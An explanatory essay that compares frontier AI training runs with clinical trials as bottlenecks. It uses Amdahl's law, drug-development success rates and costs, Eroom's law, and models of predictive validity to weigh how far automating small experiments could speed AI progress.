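# Do frontier training runs limit AI research the way clinical trials limit drug development?

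## The two pipelines and the question about their last stage

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Its developer produces it in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months. A frontier training run is at or near the largest scale that any developer uses at the time, and is meant to produce a model for release. A lot of cheaper research comes before it, and AI systems now do a growing part of that research. How much this will speed up AI progress depends on how much of that progress has to wait for frontier runs.

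Drug development is a possible precedent. Laboratories have become much better at finding promising molecules, but the supply of new medicines has grown little. Each candidate still has to go through human trials, which are slow and expensive and usually fail. According to a 2026 article in ProMarket, the biotechnology company Absci can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, where older methods screened libraries of millions, yet AI has barely changed the human trials that follow. If frontier training runs limit AI research in the same way, automating small experiments would still leave progress limited by the large ones.

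### From target to approved drug

A drug programme starts with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that seems to contribute to a disease. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) describes the steps that follow. Researchers first validate the target by interfering with it and seeing whether the disease process changes. For example, mice bred without a receptor called P2X7 do not develop certain kinds of heightened pain, which is evidence that a drug against the receptor might relieve pain. Researchers then use automated equipment to screen a library of compounds against the target in plates with 384 or more tiny wells. A compound whose activity holds up on a second test counts as a hit. Chemists modify the hits over many rounds to make them more potent and selective, and test the results in cells and in animals that have a version of the disease.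 Animal studies must also provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity before anyone gives the drug to a person, as Biotility's *drug development overview* explains.

US regulations divide human trials into three phases (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*). In Phase 1, doctors give the drug to about 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body processes it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests for effectiveness and common short-term side effects in up to several hundred patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides on approval, considers these trials too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. Phase 3 trials are meant to show this. They take one to four years and involve 300 to 3,000 participants, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, though the Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* puts the upper end at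 30,000 participants. The developer then submits its evidence for approval. According to Hughes and colleagues, the whole route takes 12 to 15 years and costs more than $1 billion, and drugs fail in people mainly because they do not work or are not safe.

Regulators partly decide how much proof the last phase must supply, so they can remove some of its burden by changing the rules. The FDA long asked for two rigorous studies, but in February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that one would become the default (AP, 2026). Practice had already moved that way. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) catalogued the studies behind every novel drug that the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number per approval was one. Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of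 Effectiveness* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft on when a single trial may suffice if the developer adds confirmatory evidence.

### From small experiment to released model

Frontier companies publish little about how they make their models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, took to make a much smaller model.

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pre-training the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each token better from the ones before it. Pre-training loss measures the error that remains. Over N tokens it is

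L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69; at one tenth the loss would be 2.30. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. Researchers count it in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication, and a common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per parameter per token. By that rule the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens of pre-training, took about 10²⁴ FLOP.

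Where possible, AI developers test ideas in small-scale experiments, which are training runs that use a small fraction of frontier compute. In the largest experiments it used to choose its training data, the Olmo team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using roughly 1/1,800 of the compute of the final run. Models this small often score no better than chance on tests of mathematics and programming, so a good idea and a useless one give the same result. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a small model assigned to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model can produce that answer. They used this probability as a proxy for the ability to answer correctly, much as drug researchers use a rat with a disease as a proxy for a patient.

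The team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. Developers with larger budgets can also run near-frontier experiments, which are test runs large enough (say, 1% of the final run) that researchers trust the results to hold at full scale.

The final training sequence for Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training, with two short extensions, took 47 of those days. The remaining nine went to post-training, which turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts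 more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can be based on whether the answer is right. The Olmo team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings because they could not yet predict from theory which settings would work.

Other recent developers keep this order and vary the details. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an intermediate stage of training on about 60 billion tokens of instructions, then fine-tuning on programming examples, then reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, DeepSeek did both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the second round, it fine-tuned on the best outputs the model had produced after the first round, then applied reinforcement learning again. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement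 learning, then using distillation, in which one model learns to match the outputs of others.

A developer can improve a model after the large pre-training run, so that run is not strictly the last stage. The Olmo team produced a better version, Olmo 3.1, with 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new post-training algorithm and credits essentially all its post-training gains to better synthetic tasks and practice environments. But pre-training and post-training draw on the same chips. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) explains that pre-training took up most of the cluster time, so the team had to release a preview with only light post-training. The natural counterpart of the clinical trials is full-scale pre-training and post-training together.

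Release tests come last. The developer measures the finished model on standard benchmarks, has people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and checks for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks. The developer largely decides for itself what result is good enough.

### Amdahl's law and the hypothesis

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made an observation about computers that applies to any process with several steps. Suppose that a part of the process takes a fraction f of the total time, and that this part becomes s times as fast while the rest stays as it was. Then

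speed-up = 1/((1−f) + f/s).

If a ten-hour journey takes eight hours by car and two by ferry, a car four times as fast cuts the driving to two hours and the whole journey to four, making it 2.5 times as fast. An infinitely fast car would still leave the two hours on the ferry, so no car can make the journey more than five times as fast.

In this comparison, small-scale experiments are the car and frontier training runs are the ferry. The hypothesis is that if AI systems automate only the small experiments, the large runs will become the binding constraint, meaning that expanding them would speed up the whole process most, while expanding other stages would do little. Fully automating the small experiments could at most double the pace of progress if they account for half the time it takes, or increase it tenfold if they account for nine tenths.

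The formula treats the amount of work at the last stage as fixed, which may not hold here for two reasons. First, better early research can reduce the number of failed attempts at the last stage, in medicine as in AI. Second, a Phase 3 trial normally tests one drug, whereas a frontier run can include every improvement researchers have found since the previous run. The usual measure of an improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the gains are independent and survive at full scale, ten improvements with a gain of 1.1 each multiply to about 2.6, and twenty to about 6.7. A laboratory that finds twice as many improvements between runs would then make more progress with each run on the same schedule. A fixed number of frontier runs per year therefore does not imply a fixed rate of progress, though this conclusion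 depends heavily on those two conditions.

The comparison with clinical trials is a hypothesis without an established literature behind it. The closest published argument is in Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examines whether fully automated AI research could become self-reinforcing without new hardware. They consider two obstacles, a fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months that each new model spends in training, and conclude that both would slow such a process but need not stop it. They argue that developers can use part of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If runs take two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut the next run to a third of that time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. They concede that the question is open, since progress may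 need runs that cannot keep getting shorter.

### What a trial is for, and what a training run is for

A trial cannot shrink in that way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, speculated in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that Amodei conflates the probability that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. However good the drug is, doctors still have to recruit patients and follow them while the disease runs its course.

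Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, distinguishes two purposes they serve. Phase 3 trials mainly validate a drug by confirming that it works and is safe. Small early trials mainly help researchers learn how the drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. She argues that researchers could become nearly certain about a drug only with human data from these early trials, because cells and animals capture human biology imperfectly. Automated drug design would therefore still depend on early trials, even if near-certainty made validation a formality.

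A frontier training run partly validates earlier work and partly contributes to new research. The developer finds out whether the loss falls as predicted from smaller runs and whether the finished model passes its tests. This validation is more gradual than in most clinical trials, since engineers can watch the loss from the first day and intervene. The run also helps later research, because some behaviours may appear only in large models and one model's outputs can be used to train the next, as happened with DeepSeek-R1.

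But a training run's main job is to make the product, which no trial does. The pill exists before Phase 3 begins, and the trial adds knowledge about it and, with luck, permission to sell it. If developers could predict results perfectly, a Phase 3 trial would have only a legal purpose, but a model would still have to be trained. In that respect the run is harder to do without. It is easier to shorten, though, because its length depends on chips and algorithms, while a trial may have to wait for patients to break bones, which no algorithm can speed up.

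### Five tests

Whether frontier runs limit AI research as trials limit drug development comes down to five questions about the last stage.

1. Does it take most of the money? In AI the main rival is experimental compute, the computing power that developers spend on research and trial runs and not on the final training of released models.
2. Does it take most of the time between an idea and a product?
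3. Does it fail often? Attrition is the share of candidates that enter a stage and do not pass it. For drugs, the likelihood of approval is the probability that a programme entering a given phase eventually wins approval.
4. Does it fail in ways that cheap tests do not foresee? Predictive validity, written r, is the correlation between a candidate's score in a cheap early test and its true value in the final setting. In AI much of the work of prediction falls to scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute.
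5. Does it resist replacement by more thought? Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so a laboratory with unlimited automated researchers and few chips would soon stop gaining from more researchers.

The answers can differ widely, as they do in Teslo's example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to drugs predicts the human response so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, against 57.8% across all diseases. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, each success costs C/p on average, so at the same cost per trial, the higher success rate saves about 31% of the Phase 3 cost of each success. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To show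 that a drug prevents fractures, a developer has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at $500 million to $1 billion per trial. Cheap generic treatments probably deter developers as well, so the cost of the trial may not be the only reason. Still, good prediction did not make the last stage cheap or quick, and a frontier training run could also hold up progress through its expense and duration, even if it never failed.

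## Records of drug programmes: where candidates fail and what it costs

Analysts have measured how often drugs fail in clinical trials and how much time and money the trials take. We can use their figures to estimate how much of the cost and delay would remain if early research became instant and free, or if it could predict which drugs would fail.

### How analysts count failures

Most studies count programmes, where a programme is one drug under development for one disease. For each phase, analysts take the programmes that advanced to the next phase during a given period (A) and those that their developers suspended (S), and calculate

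success rate = A/(A + S).

The success rate for a phase excludes programmes that are still in it. If 17 programmes advance from Phase II, 43 stop and 40 are still in Phase II, the success rate is 17/60, or 28%. Multiplying the rates for the three phases and the regulator's review gives the likelihood of approval for a drug entering Phase I.

The trade association BIO and the data company Citeline applied this method to 12,728 transitions in 9,704 programmes between 2011 and 2020. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports their success rates as 52.0% in Phase I, 28.9% in Phase II, 57.8% in Phase III and 90.6% at the final review, which multiply to a 7.9% likelihood of approval for a programme entering Phase I. BIO put the average time from Phase I to approval at 10.5 years.

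Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), written for Citeline, updated the figures with 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023. Success rates in the three phases had fallen to 47.3%, 28.0% and 55.0%, and 91.8% of applications passed review, so the overall likelihood of approval was 6.7%. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) lists 4,364 industry trials completed and 1,002 terminated in 2025. These counts cannot be used to update the 6.7%, because completed trials include those that showed the drug did not work.

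Developers suspend many programmes for commercial reasons, and the method counts these as failures, so a low success rate does not mean that all the other drugs were useless or dangerous. Chancellor names a lack of market potential as a leading reason for suspension, especially in cancer, where so many companies pursue similar drugs that only the most distinctive are likely to sell. The calculation also multiplies rates from different drugs, since many of those in Phase III during the ten years had entered Phase I before that period began.

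The decline may be partly good news. The share of programmes passing Phase I fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23. Companies once used Phase I mainly to check safety in healthy volunteers. According to Chancellor, they increasingly enrol patients, look for early signs that the drug works, and stop weak candidates before the expensive trials. But Phase III success has also fallen, which worries him because those failures cost the most. Companies also now work more on cancer, where the likelihood of approval is 4.7%, against 19.1% for blood disorders.

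### Why some estimates are twice as high

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found that 13.8% of drug programmes reached approval, based on industry trials from 2000 to 2015. The usual method gave 6.9% on the same data. The difference comes from missing records. If a database contains a drug's Phase 1 and Phase 3 trials but no Phase 2 trial, Wong and colleagues assume that the drug passed Phase 2, whereas the usual method does not count that success.

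Suppose a database shows 100 finished Phase 2 programmes, 30 of which advanced, and another 20 drugs that appear in Phase 3 without any record of Phase 2. The usual method gives a success rate of 30/100, or 30%. Counting the 20 drugs as inferred Phase 2 successes gives 50/120, or 42%. Such differences multiply over several phases.

Wong and colleagues consider their method more accurate when records are incomplete, but it can recover only missing successes. A drug with a recorded later trial must have passed the earlier one, while a drug that failed in an unrecorded first trial does not appear in the data at all. The true rate for those years therefore probably lies between 6.9% and 13.8%. Wong, Siah and Lo's *Corrigendum* (2018) corrects several of their rates for Phases 2 and 3 but lists no error in these two overall figures.

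Schuhmacher and colleagues reached a similarly high figure with a different method. They counted 2,092 substances that 18 large companies took into trials between 2006 and 2022, and 274 new drugs that the FDA approved for the same companies. The average success rate across companies was 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Because they counted substances, a drug that fails against four diseases and works against a fifth is one success, whereas Citeline would count one success and four failures.

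The choice of companies probably matters too. Large companies obtained 65% of their newly approved drugs from outside, mostly from biotechnology firms. A company that buys a drug after promising early results gains a likely success without adding the failures of similar drugs that nobody bought to its record. The dates add some error in both directions, because some drugs approved soon after 2006 had begun trials earlier, and many that entered trials shortly before 2022 had not had time to be approved.

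*Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) avoided the problem of purchased drugs by following only compounds that large companies had developed themselves. It estimated that 11.8% of the 1,442 such compounds that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007 would eventually win approval. So a compound that enters human trials seems to have about a 12% to 14% chance of being approved for at least one disease, while the chance that a drug is approved for a particular disease is closer to 7%.

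### From 15 candidates to one medicine

The Citeline rates also show how many programmes a company has to start for each approval. If each programme entering a phase has probability p of eventual approval, the company needs an average of 1/p such programmes per approval.

| Stage | Success rate | Programmes needed per approval | Needed if Phase II success doubled to 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 15.0 | 7.5 |
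| Phase II | 28.0% | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A larger share of candidates fails in Phase II than in any other phase. If better early research doubled the Phase II success rate, a company could start half as many programmes for the same number of medicines. It would still need two Phase III programmes for each approval, and these are the most expensive. At the average costs per phase that DiMasi and colleagues found, trial spending per approval would fall by 31%, from about $1.3 billion to $0.9 billion. This estimate is rough because the costs and success rates come from different samples.

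The comparison with AI depends on whether a frontier training run resembles Phase III alone or the whole series of trials. The failure rate is 45% in Phase III and 93% across the whole series, and most of those failures happen before the final trial.

### What the trials cost

DiMasi and colleagues asked ten companies what they had spent on 106 randomly selected drugs. In 2013 dollars, the average drug cost $25.3 million in Phase I, $58.6 million in Phase II and $255.4 million in Phase III. Since 59.5% of drugs reached Phase II and 21.1% reached Phase III, the expected cost of trials for a drug entering Phase I was, in millions of dollars,

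25.3 + 0.595 × 58.6 + 0.211 × 255.4 ≈ 114.

Dividing this by the 11.8% likelihood of approval gives $965 million per approved drug. Research before the trials added $430 million, bringing the total to $1,395 million. Trials made up 69% of that total.

A successful drug with average costs would need only $339 million for its own trials, so nearly two thirds of the $965 million pays for drugs that fail.

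Investors also wait years for any return. DiMasi and colleagues accounted for this by adding 10.5% a year, roughly what the money could have earned elsewhere, which raised the total to $2,558 million. The trials' share fell to 57% because money spent on early research is tied up the longest.

Critics dispute the size of these totals. Love (2016) objects in *The Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* that they rest on a confidential and opaque sample. The Tufts centre behind the study also receives some of its funding from drug companies. In *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, Sertkaya and Berger (2024) used public and private data to estimate a cost of $879 million per approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital. This is about a third of the DiMasi total.

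Sertkaya and Berger also cite a 2018 study by Moore and colleagues that put the median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind that supports approval, at $19 million. This is hard to compare with the $255 million for Phase III, because a few very expensive trials can raise an average far above the median, and a programme usually runs several trials in the phase (2.8 on average, according to Wong and colleagues). But the share of spending that goes to trials is much less disputed than the total. Sertkaya and Berger's own model puts it at 68% before accounting for failures and the cost of capital, almost the same as the 69% from DiMasi and colleagues.

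### How much instant early research would save

Sertkaya and Berger quote DiMasi and colleagues' estimate that the clinical stage lasts about 95 months and the preclinical stage 31. By Amdahl's law, if preclinical work took no time, development would be about 1.3 times as fast ((31 + 95)/95).

This figure is somewhat too low, because the 31 months begin when chemists first make or isolate the compound and so leave out the search for a target and for a compound that acts on it. Schuhmacher and colleagues give an average of 14 years from the initial idea to a drug's launch, with 8 to 10 years between the first human trial and approval. If everything before the first trial took no time, development would be 1.4 to 1.75 times as fast.

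These limits apply to how soon a single drug arrives. Companies can develop many drugs at once, so the number of new medicines per year could rise by more if companies had the money and patients for the additional trials. If early research were free, each approval would cost $965 million instead of $1,395 million before the cost of capital, and the same budget would pay for 1.45 times as many drugs.

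Better selection of candidates could increase approvals more than free early research would. If companies knew in advance which drugs would succeed but spent as much as before on early research, each approval would cost $769 million, and the same budget would pay for 1.8 times as many approvals as it does now. If early research were also free, it would pay for 4.1 times as many. Each drug would still spend about eight years in trials and review. Automation can therefore greatly increase the number of successful products even if it hardly shortens the wait for each one, provided that it improves the candidates as well as making them cheaper.

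### Why trials take so long

According to Wong and colleagues, the median trial lasts 1.6 years in Phase 1, 2.9 years in Phase 2 and 3.8 years in Phase 3. Unsuccessful drugs do not necessarily leave the process quickly. Phase 2 trials of drugs that went no further were eight months shorter than those of drugs that advanced, but unsuccessful Phase 3 trials were three months longer than successful ones.

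Some of this time is biological. A drug needs time to act and to cause side effects, and chronic diseases may take years to progress. The trial also has to continue until enough patients have reached its endpoint, the outcome by which researchers judge the drug. The expected number of such events is roughly

events = participants × years × annual rate.

Suppose 2% of patients with a heart condition have a stroke each year, and researchers need 300 strokes to tell whether a drug prevents them. They could follow 5,000 patients for three years or 15,000 for one. A company can therefore shorten the follow-up by enrolling more patients. But finding the extra patients takes time, and a one-year trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts or whether harm appears in the third year.

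Recruitment delays are mainly organisational. Companies have to find hospitals, negotiate a contract with each, and look for patients who meet the criteria and agree to take part. Better use of medical records can speed this up, although the number of patients with a rare disease is limited.

Policy can lengthen the time trials spend waiting for biological outcomes. Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as bone density that predicts the outcome patients care about, so that companies do not have to wait for the outcome itself. Qualifying bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, which Teslo attributes to scattered data, weak incentives to fund work that benefits every company, and a slow and opaque approval process. But regulators have reason to be cautious, because a drug may improve a measurement without helping the patient.

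Regulation causes more direct delays before and after the trials. Before the first human trial in the United States, the FDA and an ethics board have to review the plans. The FDA has only 30 days to object, so preparing the animal and manufacturing data it asks for probably causes much of the delay at this stage. After the last trial, the FDA took an average of 16 months to review an application between 2000 and 2012, according to DiMasi and colleagues.

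### Proposals for faster trials

Teslo favours wider use of surrogate endpoints, partly because they shorten trials, which attracts investment. She cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Short-term surrogates support about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but about half of those for solid tumours. The same study estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

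For early trials, Teslo would copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most of them and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast as American ones.

The US government has similar aims. In June 2026 it announced Operation Trial Blazer, which is supposed to shorten Phase I timelines by 6 to 12 months and bring back trials that have moved to China and Australia (Fierce Biotech, *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials*). The plan includes clearer manufacturing requirements, less animal testing and computer models to choose doses. It also includes a pilot programme, formally announced on 15 September, in which drug companies work with research institutions to reach human testing sooner (Wu 2026, *FDA launches pilot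 program to speed up early US drug research*). Saving even 12 of the 126 months from compound to approval would make the process only about 1.1 times as fast.

In April 2026 the FDA announced a plan to remove the pauses between phases (FDA, 2026). In two initial trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, the agency receives safety signals and results during the trial instead of waiting for the company's final analysis. It hopes eventually to run trials continuously from one phase to the next. However, in the DiMasi data, Phase I work lasted 33 months on average but Phase II began only 20 months after Phase I started, which suggests that many developers already overlap the phases. Removing the remaining pauses may therefore save less time than the agency expects.

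A voucher scheme introduced in 2025 aims to cut the final review from 10–12 months to one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities. Seven drugs had won approval through it by June 2026, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials*. That month, representatives of patients and industry called for the scheme to be paused, saying that the selection process was opaque and that the agency's leaders had interfered.

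Sertkaya and Berger consulted an expert panel on ten possible reforms and estimated how much each would reduce the total cost of developing a drug. More efficient FDA review and better communication with companies would save the most, at 27.1%. Adaptive trials, which researchers can modify partway through under rules that keep the results valid, came second at 22.8%, and simpler trial plans with fewer amendments came third at 22.2%. Surrogate endpoints would save 13.3% on average across all diseases.

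The ten reforms come from a literature review that ran from 2016 to 2018, and the estimate for FDA review leaves out the extra resources the agency might need. The industry has since adopted several of the reforms, so the remaining savings are probably smaller. Even so, the largest estimate is close to the 31% that companies would save if all research before human trials were free, based on DiMasi and colleagues' figures.

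## Why cheaper early discovery has not produced more medicines

Drug development between 1950 and 2010 is a partial test of how much it helps to make early research cheaper. Many tools of early research became hundreds or thousands of times more productive over that period, yet the cost of each new drug rose about a hundredfold. One explanation is that researchers learned to test far more candidates without getting better at predicting which ones would work in people. The first trial results for AI-designed drugs give some evidence on whether AI will change this.

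### Eroom's law

From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly 100-fold decline. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell and colleagues, described this trend and called it Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because the trend is the opposite of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

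Early research improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. The cost of screening a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

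The cost per new drug rose, as Eroom's law describes, because spending grew much faster than approvals. The number of approvals did not fall, and the FDA approved 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, according to Scannell's OECD essay, *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Approvals are also a crude measure of output, because a vaccine that ends a pandemic and a drug slightly better than an existing one count as one each, and approval requires different evidence today than it did in the 1960s.

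The 2012 paper gave four main causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* also highlights. New drugs have to compete with cheap old ones, much as a new pop song would struggle to sell if everyone could have the whole Beatles catalogue for almost nothing. When a drug's patent expires, other companies sell copies, often at about 10% of the original price. These generics have grown from a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now.

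The second cause is that regulators have become more cautious and ask for more evidence. The third is the companies' habit of spending freely on research, which they could afford for a long time. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but research spending now exceeds profits. The fourth is too much faith in basic biology and mass screening, which made early research more productive but did not make drugs more likely to succeed in trials.

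The first cause has only a weak counterpart in AI. A new drug for high blood pressure competes with the old ones, while a new model can include most of its predecessors' improvements. The fourth cause applies more directly to AI, because automating small-scale experiments would also let researchers test many more ideas cheaply.

The downward trend ended around 2010. Approvals per year have roughly doubled since then, and approvals per dollar have also risen, though Scannell calls that rise modest compared with the earlier fall. He attributes the improvement partly to genetics, which helps researchers find patients who share the same biological fault, often in rare diseases. As a result, the average new drug suits fewer patients, so the benefit to public health has probably grown less than the number of approvals. The overall odds of success in trials have not improved either, judging by the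 decline in Citeline's figures.

### How a slightly worse test can cancel a large gain in speed

Scannell and Bosley built a statistical model to see which changes in research could explain such a decline. Each candidate drug has a score in an early test and a true value, both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two, r, is the test's predictive validity. The test ranks candidates perfectly at r = 1 and at random at r = 0.

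Researchers pass every candidate whose test score is at least a. A candidate is good if its true value is at least b. The model's main measure of success is the share of passed candidates that are good:

share good = P(score ≥ a and value ≥ b) / P(score ≥ a).

The threshold a also represents the speed of testing, because faster testing allows researchers to be choosier. If they accept only the top hundredth of candidates, those scoring at least 2.32, they have to test about a hundred for each one that passes. Accepting only the top thousandth raises the threshold to 3.09 and the number of tests to about a thousand.

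Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of good candidates for values of r from 0 to 0.98 and for up to ten million tests per accepted candidate. One version assumed that one candidate in 100 was good, and the other assumed one in 100,000. Over much of this range, raising r by 0.1 increased the share more than testing ten times as many candidates did. They suggest that most drug researchers would regard a change of 0.1 in r as small or would not notice it. When r was very low, even testing thousands of times as many candidates raised the share only a little. Extra testing helped most when the test was already accurate and good candidates were very rare.

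Adding more tests is a poor substitute for using a better one. In one set of calculations, a tenth of all candidates were good and each test passed the top tenth. Researchers had to screen 14 candidates for each good one they found with a single test at r = 0.9, 33 with two tests at r = 0.7, and 70 with three at r = 0.6. The single test also passed a larger share of the good candidates. A second test can make selection worse if it correlates closely with the first but only weakly with outcomes in patients, because it repeats the first test's mistakes and rejects good candidates for irrelevant reasons.

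The model may explain Eroom's law. Some diseases have excellent early tests. An antibiotic that cures an infected animal, for instance, will often cure a person. Companies found good drugs for these diseases, the patents expired, and cheap generics left little reason to look for more. Research moved to conditions with poor tests, such as Alzheimer's disease and advanced solid cancers. The average r of the tests in use would then fall even as every laboratory became faster. The industry's most productive period, roughly 1940 to 1970, fits this account. Researchers tested few drugs then, often with little rigour, but they observed the effects directly in patients, at a risk that no ethics committee would accept today.

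This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how r changed over those 60 years. To measure it precisely for one disease, researchers would have to give many candidates to both animals and people, including those that looked bad in animals. The model shows that a modest fall in r could offset a huge gain in speed, but not how much of the decline came from a fall in r rather than from stricter regulation or competition with generics.

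### Picking the best of N candidates

A simpler version of the model makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Researchers test N candidates once and take the one with the highest score into trials. With normal distributions, a candidate's true quality is

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise has an average of 0 and does not depend on the score. The winner's expected quality is therefore r times its expected score, which is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

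| Candidates tested | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality, r = 0.33 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.60 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

At r = 0.5, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.93. Testing only 100 candidates at r = 0.8 does slightly better, at 2.01. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.33 while the number of candidates rises from 100 to 10,000, expected quality barely changes, from 1.25 to 1.27.

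The table also shows how easily researchers can mistake faster testing for progress. At r = 0.5, the top-scoring candidate out of 10,000 has an expected score of 3.85 but an expected quality of only 1.93. This gap widens as researchers test more candidates, and they discover it only in the trials.

Improving a test becomes more valuable as testing gets cheaper, because each extra candidate adds less than the one before. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 helps a laboratory with 100 candidates as much as testing four or five times as many, and helps a laboratory with 10,000 candidates as much as testing about 30 times as many.

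Cheap testing still helps in this model. Suppose a drug succeeds in trials if its true quality is at least 2. At r = 0.5, the winner of 100 candidates has about a 20% chance of success, and the winner of 10,000 has about a 47% chance. If r had stayed the same since 1950, faster screening should have made drugs noticeably more likely to succeed. It did not, which suggests that r fell, the requirements rose, or both.

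The example assumes normal distributions and a single selection step, and real drug discovery has neither. Chemists improve candidates over many rounds and test them in several ways. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, found similar results. The formula also assumes that a test predicts as well among the highest scores as among average ones. If some compounds score very high because of a quirk in the test, screening more compounds will help less than the table suggests.

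Similarly, in AI research, automating small-scale experiments raises the number of ideas tested (N), and the benefit depends on how well small runs predict large ones. But one frontier run can combine many improvements, so a developer can benefit from having more good ideas even if the best one is hardly better than before.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

If AI sped up only early research, the model would predict modest gains in trials. Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), using the drug programmes of biotechnology companies built around AI. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that by December 2023, 24 of these companies' molecules had completed Phase I and 21 had succeeded. That is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 97%. The average for other drugs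 is 40% to 65%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024), so chance alone probably does not explain the difference.

The Phase II success rate was about 40%, higher than Citeline's 28%, but the sample was small. If four out of ten drugs succeeded, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

If these rates are accurate, and Citeline's rates apply for Phase III and regulatory review, a programme entering Phase I would have an 18% chance of approval instead of 6.7%. A company would then need about six programmes per approval instead of 15.

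However, the Phase I figure probably overstates the benefit of AI. Before 2020, most AI-derived drugs in trials were repurposed, which means software had found a new use for an existing molecule. Such drugs often already have a safety record, so they should do well in Phase I, which mainly tests safety. Small companies with few drugs also have a strong incentive to continue to Phase II after an unclear result. If they do, some drugs that would have failed in Phase I will fail in Phase II instead.

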